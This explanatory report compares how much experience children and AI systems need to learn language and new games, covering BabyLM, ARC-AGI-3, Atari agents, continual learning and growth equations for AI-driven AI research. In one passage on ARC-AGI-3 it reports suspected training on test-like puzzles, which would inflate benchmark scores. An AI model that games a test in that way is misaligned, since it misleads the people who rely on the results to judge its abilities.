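Nobody has recorded everything a child hears. Researchers record parts of her day with a small device that she wears or a camera on her head, count the words per hour, and multiply. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, started from hand-made transcripts of 42 children, to whom adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour on average. He assumed 12 waking hours a day, or about 365 a month:

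1,537 words per hour × 365 hours ≈ 561,000 words a month

At that rate, a child has heard about 20 million words by her third birthday. A child one standard deviation above the average would hear 1.7 times as many, and Frank gives 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper bound for that age. The calculation assumes that adults talk to toddlers about as much as to babies, and Frank found no significant change with age in four other sets of recordings.

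Totals for older children are much less certain. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child hears 100 million to 1 billion words by the age of 13, extrapolating from a 2017 analysis by Gilkerson and colleagues of day-long recordings of children under about four. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites the same analysis for 2 to 7 million words a year, or only 26 to 91 million over 13 years. Frank's monthly rate would give about 88 million. Recordings of toddlers can't show how much to add for school, books and television, so a total for age 13 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even at the highest of these estimates, a model trained on 10^13 words would have had 10,000 times as many as the child.

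### Accelerating returns

Frank asked whether a child benefits equally from every word she hears. He used checklists on which parents ticked the words their child could say. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, and each child had at least three from different ages.

He treats each word as a bucket that language fills drop by drop until the child says the word. In his equation, the odds that she says it are proportional to her age raised to a power, κ (kappa). Age stands in for the amount of language she has heard, since she hears it at a steady rate. Every drop is the same size if κ is 1, but later drops are bigger if κ is greater than 1, which is what he means by accelerating returns. His estimates of κ for the five sets of checklists ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

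To see how much difference this makes, take a word that a typical child has an even chance of saying at 18 months, and compare two learners who hear the same amount of language:

| Age | Words heard | Chance of saying the word, κ = 1 | Chance of saying the word, κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.7 million | 40% | 1% |
| 15 months | 8.4 million | 45% | 10% |
| 18 months | 10.1 million | 50% | 50% |
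| 21 months | 11.8 million | 54% | 86% |
| 24 months | 13.5 million | 57% | 97% |

By 24 months, both learners have heard twice as much as they had by 12 months. The first is now slightly more likely to say the word, while the second has gone from almost never saying it to almost always saying it.

Frank trained small models of the GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. That is about what a three-year-old has heard. He trained ten models on each of 18 amounts of text, starting at half a million words, and tracked how well they predicted some 600 words from the parents' checklists. The models' exponents clustered around 1. The children's exponents were still far higher when he estimated them the same way.

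Each doubling of the models' training text removed the same share, about 20%, of the error that further training could still remove, so each extra word helped less than the one before. But for the children, the equivalent percentage rose as they grew.

The children's exponent is hard to interpret, however, because it measures how abruptly a child goes from not saying a word to saying it. Children who learned the same amount from each exposure to a word would produce the same steep curve if they started saying it after an almost fixed amount of learning, so steepness alone doesn't prove that they learn more from later exposures. A language model's probability for a word can rise slowly, with no moment when the model starts saying it, and the resulting curve will look gradual however much the model learns from each sentence.

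Frank provided more direct evidence by using each word's frequency in speech to children to estimate how often they had heard it before they said it. By these estimates, children needed to hear a word fewer times if they learned it later. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. The pattern was clearest for nouns, where age accounted for 38% of the variation in the number of hearings, compared with 13% or less for verbs, descriptive words and function words such as "the".

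If children do speed up, there are at least two possible reasons. One is that earlier learning makes later learning easier. A child who already knows "dog" and "ball", for example, has a good chance of working out "fetch". The other is that her memory and how fast she recognises words improve as she matures, and some of that would happen even if she heard very little language. Frank's data can't separate the two, because children who have heard more language are also older. The distinction matters for AI because only the first is a benefit of experience. Frank thinks changes in how parents talk are an unlikely cause, since parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level. He also notes that his measure depends on parents' reports and on how well a child can speak, as well as on how many words she knows.

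### The BabyLM challenge

Frank kept the design of his models fixed. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests whether a better design could learn more from the same amount of language. Entrants train a model from scratch on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers' text for the larger category includes transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English, but entrants may use their own instead.

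A limit on the amount of training text means little if a model can train on it any number of times, as the first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge allowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers then capped repetition, partly because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times and partly because the old rule favoured teams with more computers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in the current round, gives the limits as 100 million words of total exposure for the smaller category and 1 billion for the larger, so a model can go through its text ten times.

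The third round, in 2025, drew 32 models. The most successful approaches changed the model's structure or what it had to predict during training. Many entrants presented the text from easiest to hardest, but this was less effective. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports a similar pattern from the first round, in which ordering the text brought a significant improvement in only one case.

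Progress from one year to the next was small. The organisers retrained the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, under the new limits as a baseline. With 100 million words, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, higher than the 58.4 Charpentier and colleagues report for the entry that won the category. With 10 million words, the winning entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3.

The fourth BabyLM round is part of the EMNLP 2026 conference. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), announces a new multilingual category, and BabyLM's website lists English, Dutch and Chinese as the test languages. Scores so far are provisional. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that had the highest score in the 100-million-word category on a test of everyday knowledge, with 59.5% compared with 50% for guessing. In early May, the best score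 in the same category on a test of English grammar was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that a separate contest for Chinese attracted 28 models from 18 teams.

### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM results bear on Noam Chomsky's argument that the sentences a child hears are consistent with many grammars, so the child must be born with constraints that rule out most of them. A language model starts without these constraints, so the argument would be weaker if a model could learn grammar from as little language as a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer and concluded that these models had not yet refuted Chomsky, but had not proved him right either.

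The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs in a single feature, as in "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. The best score for a model that only predicted the next word was 75%. Individual adults score close to 90%.

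The models did worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite in support of Chomsky. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. Forming questions was especially hard. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" rather than "is", although "is" comes first. Models scored barely above chance on such questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. A tenfold increase in data had also added only five points to GPT-BERT's score on the ordinary constructions. More text of the same kind may therefore be a slow way to close the remaining gap.

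Bazin and colleagues argue that models given a child's amount of language can fairly be compared with adults, because children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. A model trained on 100 million words gets twice that many, and may go through them ten times. The adult score is not very precise, since it comes from 20 paid volunteers who each judged 335 pairs. Pooling their answers raises it to 96%.

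A more serious problem is that a model's probabilities differ from a speaker's judgments. People can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version of it. A model's probability for a sentence depends on its meaning and how common its words are, as well as its grammar, so a strange but grammatical sentence can get a lower probability than a familiar mistake. Comparing sentences that are almost identical removes much of this effect, but it doesn't show that the model has anything like a speaker's sense of what is grammatical. Some linguists also think that comparing people with models in this way gives people the harder task.

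Researchers also agree little on what mix of language would be realistic. GPT-BERT's winning version got two-thirds of its text from educational web pages and material written by a larger language model, and only about a tenth from speech to children. Yet training on more childlike text does not seem to help. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Either speech to children is no more useful for learning grammar than an encyclopaedia, or children learn something from it that these models do not.

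### One household at a time

A contest corpus mixes text from thousands of speakers, whereas a child learns mostly from a few people in one home. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on the speech in individual homes. They used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. The 20 English-speaking families supplied about 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, ranging from about 1,000 to 725,000 per family.

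On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, GPT-2 models trained on text from one family averaged 55%, and a model trained on text from all 20 families scored 67%. On everyday knowledge, both scored 50%, no better than guessing. Models therefore begin to learn grammar from far less text than they need to learn how the world works. But at Frank's rate, the whole collection equals at most about five months of a child's listening, so the models' failure to learn about the world is poor evidence about what a full three years would teach them.

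Feng and Frank then trained 144 models, nine for each of 16 children, on the same amount of text, 100,000 words each, which is less than a child hears in a week. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average, which means it gave each word about 1.7 times as high a probability. On recordings made 6 to 12 months after the training data, the advantage was still about 0.46 bits.

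Most of this advantage had little to do with grammar. About 95% of it came from words that were not in the model's training data, which made up only 6% of the test. They included names, household expressions and errors in the transcripts. A much simpler program that only counts sequences of up to five words produced a very similar pattern of resemblances between homes. When Feng and Frank kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from up to 18 children, the models got better at predicting speech from the whole group, but their grammar scores did not clearly change.

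A real child generalises from the language she hears in one household. Feng and Frank suggest that stronger built-in assumptions about language might help her, along with what she sees and does with other people, but they did not test this.

### Seeing and answering back

A transcript leaves out what a child sees, such as the dog a parent points to while saying "dog". Adding images should help if this is the main thing missing, but the results so far are poor. In BabyLM's category for text with images, no entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Sight could still matter to children's learning, since the contest used images with captions, whereas a parent can name an object just as a toddler looks at it or picks it up.

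Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on ordinary text, then used reinforcement learning to improve its stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. A model that had read 90 million words and then received 1 million words of input in this second stage wrote higher-scoring stories than a model that had read 500 million words. The researchers describe the 1 million words of interaction as having the same effect as 410 million words of reading.

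That comparison makes interaction look more efficient than it was. Both models read from the same collection of 90 million words, so the second model's additional 410 million words repeated text it had already seen. The first model's million words of input also exclude the practice it got from writing about 331,000 stories of up to 100 tokens each. The marks came from the same larger model that had supplied the feedback, so they were not a fully independent test. The training made no difference on most of the standard BabyLM tests, though the model got slightly better at keeping track of objects in a story. A version that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories but still got marks close to zero, so this sort of feedback seems to need a fair amount of reading first.

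### Why one ratio cannot describe the gap

The factor of ten thousand to a million is for total intake, and the gap differs from skill to skill. It looks far smaller for common grammar, because a model trained on 100 million words scores within a few points of an individual adult. But the best models trained on that much text do only slightly better than chance on everyday knowledge.

The ratio also depends on the child's age. If children, as they grow, need to hear a new word fewer times to learn it, a model may look only moderately inefficient compared with a one-year-old but very inefficient compared with a four-year-old.

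Frank found no acceleration in small models, but large ones may differ. In-context learning, which is learning from material in the prompt, is the closest a language model comes to the way the preschooler learned "ibex". Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism for it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and no model in these studies was trained on that much text. The studies therefore compare how children and models start to learn a language, and provide little evidence about how readily a fully trained model learns something new.

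They also don't cover skills that people acquire later, such as running an experiment or managing a project, for which nobody has a comparable count of experience. BabyLM offers a little evidence about how successive systems improve, because it holds the data fixed while the designs change. Among systems trained on 100 million words, none of the 2025 entries in the main category beat GPT-BERT on the language tests. But most of these entrants were small academic teams with modest computing power, and a large company might improve on GPT-BERT much faster if it had a commercial reason to train on so few words.

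## People and AI learning new games and tasks

Word counts allow only a rough comparison between a childhood and a training run, because the two have so little in common. Games allow a closer comparison, because an experimenter can give a person and a machine the same unfamiliar game and count the moves or hours each needs. In March 2026, the best AI systems could barely start a set of puzzle games that members of the public solved in minutes. By September, one system was finishing almost all of them, usually in fewer moves than a typical successful human player.

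### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces those games, 135 in all. AI researcher François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, so the games test how quickly a player learns rather than how well she can eventually play.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press one of five keys, undo her last move or click on a square, and nothing changes until she acts. Nobody tells her the rules or the aim. She might press a key, watch a block slide until it meets a grey line, and several moves later suspect that the block belongs inside a frame on the far side. The first level serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers relied only on very basic ideas, such as objects persisting and bumping into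 each other, and left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things.

The score for each level compares the AI's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

Squaring the ratio punishes waste, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the AI can reason for as long as it likes between them. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions:

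| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50 | 16% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The AI finished four of the five levels, but its total is only 3.67 out of a possible 15, or about 24%. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failing to finish levels.

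The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Half of their attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished all the levels, so its claim that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that every human can. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among only the players who completed it, so an AI that matches it is doing better than an average member of the public. *VISTA* (2026) describes another test, AI GameStore, which gave 106 people two minutes for each game and uses the median score of everyone who played as its human standard.

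When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the best model on its hidden games was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in a separate competition, which isn't comparable with Astra's because that competition uses other hidden games and limits running time to nine hours.

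The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months measures how fast successive models improved. Only the action counts show how much a single model learns from a new game.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the record of the game when it grew too long.

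| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best score on the Standard harness. Retaining its thoughts from earlier moves mattered more than thinking harder about the next one. On the Standard harness, the model is like a person who forgets her train of thought after every move and has to reconstruct it from her notes. This reconstruction also takes time and tokens. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used about half as many tokens.

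OpenAI had found the same weakness in an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with the two settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

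ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the people could remember their earlier thinking. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve.

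By this count, Astra needed less experience of a new game than the people did. But the count leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The count also leaves out Astra's training. A developer could prepare a model by training it on huge numbers of artificial puzzles of the same kind, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC tests. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours, which wasn't in the prompt. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

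Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, cleared every level of all five, and the paper did not find that people needed fewer steps than the model, as they had in the originals. It concludes that visual and spatial reasoning accounted for part of the difficulty. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, though, and text can't reproduce some of the spatial puzzles exactly. The foundation had argued that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game with a harness that included a suitable strategy, although it stayed at 0% on another game with the same harness.

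Even perfect scores would show only a narrow kind of learning. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Most sessions are also short, whereas a new employee has to find out over months what her manager wants, and some of what she learns in the first week will turn out to be wrong.

### Atari games, from 38 days to two hours

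The first well-known comparison of this kind used games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, described DQN, a network that learned each of 49 games from the screen and the score. For each game, DQN started with random parameters and trained for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The professional games tester it was compared with had practised each game for about two hours. DQN got at least three-quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the games.

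Later systems first became better players and then quicker learners:

| Learner | Play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester (2015) | 2 hours | the human standard |
| DQN (2015) | about 900 hours | at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | up to about 370,000 hours | above the human standard on all 57 games |
| Agent57's successor (2022) | up to about 1,900 hours | above the human standard on all 57 games |
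| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | about 2 hours | 1.3 times the human standard on the median game |

Agent57, another DeepMind system, needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human standard on its slowest game. At 60 frames a second, that is 42 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut the requirement by a factor of 200. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used only 400,000 frames, slightly under two hours of play, and beat the human standard on most games in a smaller set. Its average score was 2.4 times the human standard, but a few very high scores pulled that average well above the median. It still did badly in some games where a player must explore for a long time before scoring any points.

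EfficientZero V2 achieved this with no prior knowledge of games and the same two hours of play as the tester. It learned to predict what the game would do next and used those predictions to try out moves it never made in the real game. It also went back over old experience repeatedly as its evaluations of moves improved. A count of real game frames does not include this extra practice.

Byrnes, whose case for brain-like AI appeared earlier, thinks that leaving out simulated practice spoils the comparison with people. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later program needed only 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learned. People can rehearse mentally too, but they focus on little else while doing so, and they can't fit in 40 million games. His objection is good if the aim is to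 compare learning methods. But simulated practice is what makes the method useful to an engineer with plenty of chips and few real examples.

The same approach works in Minecraft, a richer game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a system called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing it. The system learned to predict the game from the recordings, then practised inside its own predictions. It found diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in sequence, without having practised in the real game. It learned most of what it needed about how actions change the game even when only 100 of those hours came with a record of the keys players pressed and the rest were plain video. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work for a person.

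### Taking away what people already know

The tester in the Atari experiment had learned to see, use a joystick and fear falling long before touching the console. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge helps players.

Researchers built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and uses a key to reach a door. They then made versions with the same underlying structure but a different appearance. One version replaced every meaningful object with a plain block of colour, and another scattered distracting blocks around the screen. A third put a texture over the background so that players couldn't tell which surfaces would hold them. Others gave similar objects different appearances or turned the game on its side so that players no longer fell toward the bottom of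 the screen.

Most of these changes slowed people considerably. When the researchers hid all the main visual clues about objects at once, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves killed them. They still had a lot of prior knowledge, since they could see and steer, and they expected objects to stay where they were.

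The researchers also tested a novelty-seeking reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game of the same type. Plain blocks and misleading textures made little difference to it because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders were for. But it slowed down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

A tenfold slowdown shows that much of people's speed in a new game comes from assumptions they bring to it. It doesn't show how much of that speed would remain without any such assumptions. The altered game may also mislead players, who then have to suppress their wrong instincts as well as learn the new rules.

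In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues gave a program called EMPA the human-like assumptions that the world consists of objects, that objects affect each other when they touch, and that some objects are agents with goals. EMPA had to learn the rules of each game by generating possible rules and choosing moves that would test them. It then planned with the rules that fit the results. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as efficiently as people did, in minutes of play.

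Researchers wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand for games they already understood, rather than training a neural network from scratch. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether current training methods could produce equally useful assumptions. But EMPA learned quickly with assumptions similar to people's, and people slowed down in the altered game, where they couldn't rely on their usual assumptions. Together, these results are strong evidence that prior knowledge can account for much of the human advantage in games like these.

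### The 2026 dispute over data efficiency

Dwarkesh Patel argues that current AI models are still thousands to millions of times less data-efficient than people, and that their many abilities depend on "an unimaginably massive black hole of data". A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas companies may pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes to teach a model a professional skill.

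One possible explanation is size. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, more than any known model has parameters, and larger networks learn more from each example. Patel answers that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. His figure follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024. It predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

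error = E + A/N^0.35 + B/D^0.37

E is the error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. If a developer divides the compute budget well between size and data, the second and third terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the second term, so the third could double without raising the total. Because the third term is proportional to 1/D^0.37, the developer could reduce the data by a factor of 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5. A reader of Patel's essay objected that the formula describes error in predicting text, and that a small fall in this error might bring a large jump in the ability to learn from a few examples. That is possible, but nobody has trained a model large enough to find out.

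Patel's critics object to his comparison. A person who takes up driving or a new game already has years of experience, on top of whatever evolution built in. The closest equivalent for a model is learning a skill after pretraining, either from fine-tuning (a short period of further training) or from material in its prompt. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, argues that neural networks are roughly as good as people at learning from little data in narrow, like-for-like comparisons. He finds it puzzling that they still need so much pretraining.

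One comparison he has in mind is learning a language from a book. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes giving the model a grammar manual for Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak. Using only in-context learning, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The human standard came from only one person, and both learners already knew other languages.

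Some critics deny that people learn from less data than AI does, because a child takes in an enormous amount through her eyes and ears. Gwern finds this unconvincing because most sensory data is repetitive, and deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability despite receiving much less of it. He is equally sceptical of the idea that children learn efficiently by choosing what to learn, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times.

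Driving shows how much depends on where one starts counting. Suppose a 17-year-old needs 30 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, which at an average of 25 miles an hour is 8 million hours:

8,000,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 270,000

On that count the machine needed some 270,000 times as much experience. But if the teenager has been awake for 15 hours a day all her life, she has about 93,000 hours of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do:

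8,000,000 ÷ 93,000 ≈ 86

Neither ratio measures learning ability. The figure of 86 understates the machine's disadvantage, because very little of the teenager's life was about traffic. The figure of 270,000 overstates it, because Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered most of those miles, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The network must also be small enough to run on a computer inside the car, and a smaller network needs more data to make up for its size. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes up four bits. The teenager's brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses.

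Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours with Waymo's total is unfair, and proposes a fairer test. Any existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The brain can therefore do something that current algorithms can't, even with the same amount of data.

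A critic replied that such a network might be too big for a car. He thought there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, if it had over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. He agreed that some ideas were still missing, especially for continuous learning and spatial navigation, but expected them to resemble existing methods and to need more compute.

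The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The experiments support the critics on one point, that a learner with suitable knowledge can pick up a new game quickly. By September 2026, at least one AI system had done so with less experience than people needed. Patel's ratio better describes what it takes to produce such a learner, and can't describe how the learner then picks up a game. Byrnes's test suggests that the difference in producing a learner is more than an accounting error. His evidence is indirect, however, and nobody has published an attempt at the full experiment. A company might have avoided it because of the cost.

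Part of the gap may also exist because internet text has been cheap, which gave developers little reason to get the most out of every page. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in a fixed collection, then added them to the training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much original text would have given, though generating the documents took additional compute.

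Takeoff speed depends partly on whether AI must become data-efficient before it can speed up AI research. Patel's readers debated a plan to automate research first and have the automated researchers find a better way to learn. One called the plan circular because it relies on systems without human-like learning to discover human-like learning. Another replied that an inefficient searcher can still find an efficient method, though it would need more resources. The second reader is right that this is possible, since evolution was a very wasteful search and it produced brains, but that doesn't establish how many more resources AI would need.

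### Learning that lasts

Astra's skill at a game came from notes and a record of play that it could consult during the game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a player gets better at the same game a week later. For a model to keep what it learns without carrying an ever longer record, its parameters have to change, and this tends to damage what it had already learned. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

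In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They taught a model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. When they trained all the parameters, the model's score on the old questions fell by 89%. With a common method that needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. Their own method used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly compared with ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

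That experiment dealt with isolated facts, whereas a useful employee also has to work out what follows from them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that read a passage, wrote out some of its implications, and trained on what it had written. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for material that led to better answers once it could no longer see the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, barely more than with no training, and 47% after training on its own material. So it retained more when it rewrote what it read, much as a student does. But as it trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

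How a model trains also affects what it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks either by having them copy correct answers or by reinforcement learning. Among models that reached similar skill on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. They argue that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its original behaviour on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to move it less, because it makes good answers the model already produces more common, while copying can pull the model towards answers it would never have given.

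Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, which many jobs lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by using in-context learning. One copy of the model has an expert's demonstration in its prompt and acts as teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. This stores in the model's parameters what it could otherwise do only while the example was in its prompt. The method gave better results on new tasks than training the model to copy the demonstrations directly, with much less forgetting. A single model also learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

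These experiments suggest that engineers can reduce forgetting, at least over a handful of skills or a limited set of facts. None of them followed a model through months of varied work. The researchers also chose passages, questions or demonstrations that were worth learning from, while an employee has to decide for herself which of the day's events to remember and which of her colleagues' habits to ignore.

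## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how quickly improvements would become harder to find. Economists have studied the same question for ordinary technology since the 1990s, and several groups have adapted their equations to AI research. The equations give the conditions under which AI progress would speed itself up, but whether those conditions hold depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

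### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when the same result takes half as much compute, and let R stand for the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research increases.

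A fixed staff of people would therefore make slower and slower progress. But suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R, with a new constant k, gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^λ × S^(−β) = k × S^(λ−β)

A doubling of S now has two opposite effects. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the additional researchers raise the growth rate by 52% and the harder problems cut it by 29%. Overall, the growth rate rises by 7%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Progress accelerates whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input.

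Suppose the first doubling takes three months and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the growth rate changes only at the end of each doubling:

| | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 months | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| λ = β | 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 | 0.7 | 3 months | 7.6 months | 50 months |

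Software ends up about a thousand times as efficient in all three cases. Progress can't accelerate when r is below 1, but even when r is well below 1 and progress is slowing down, software reaches this level in just over four years.

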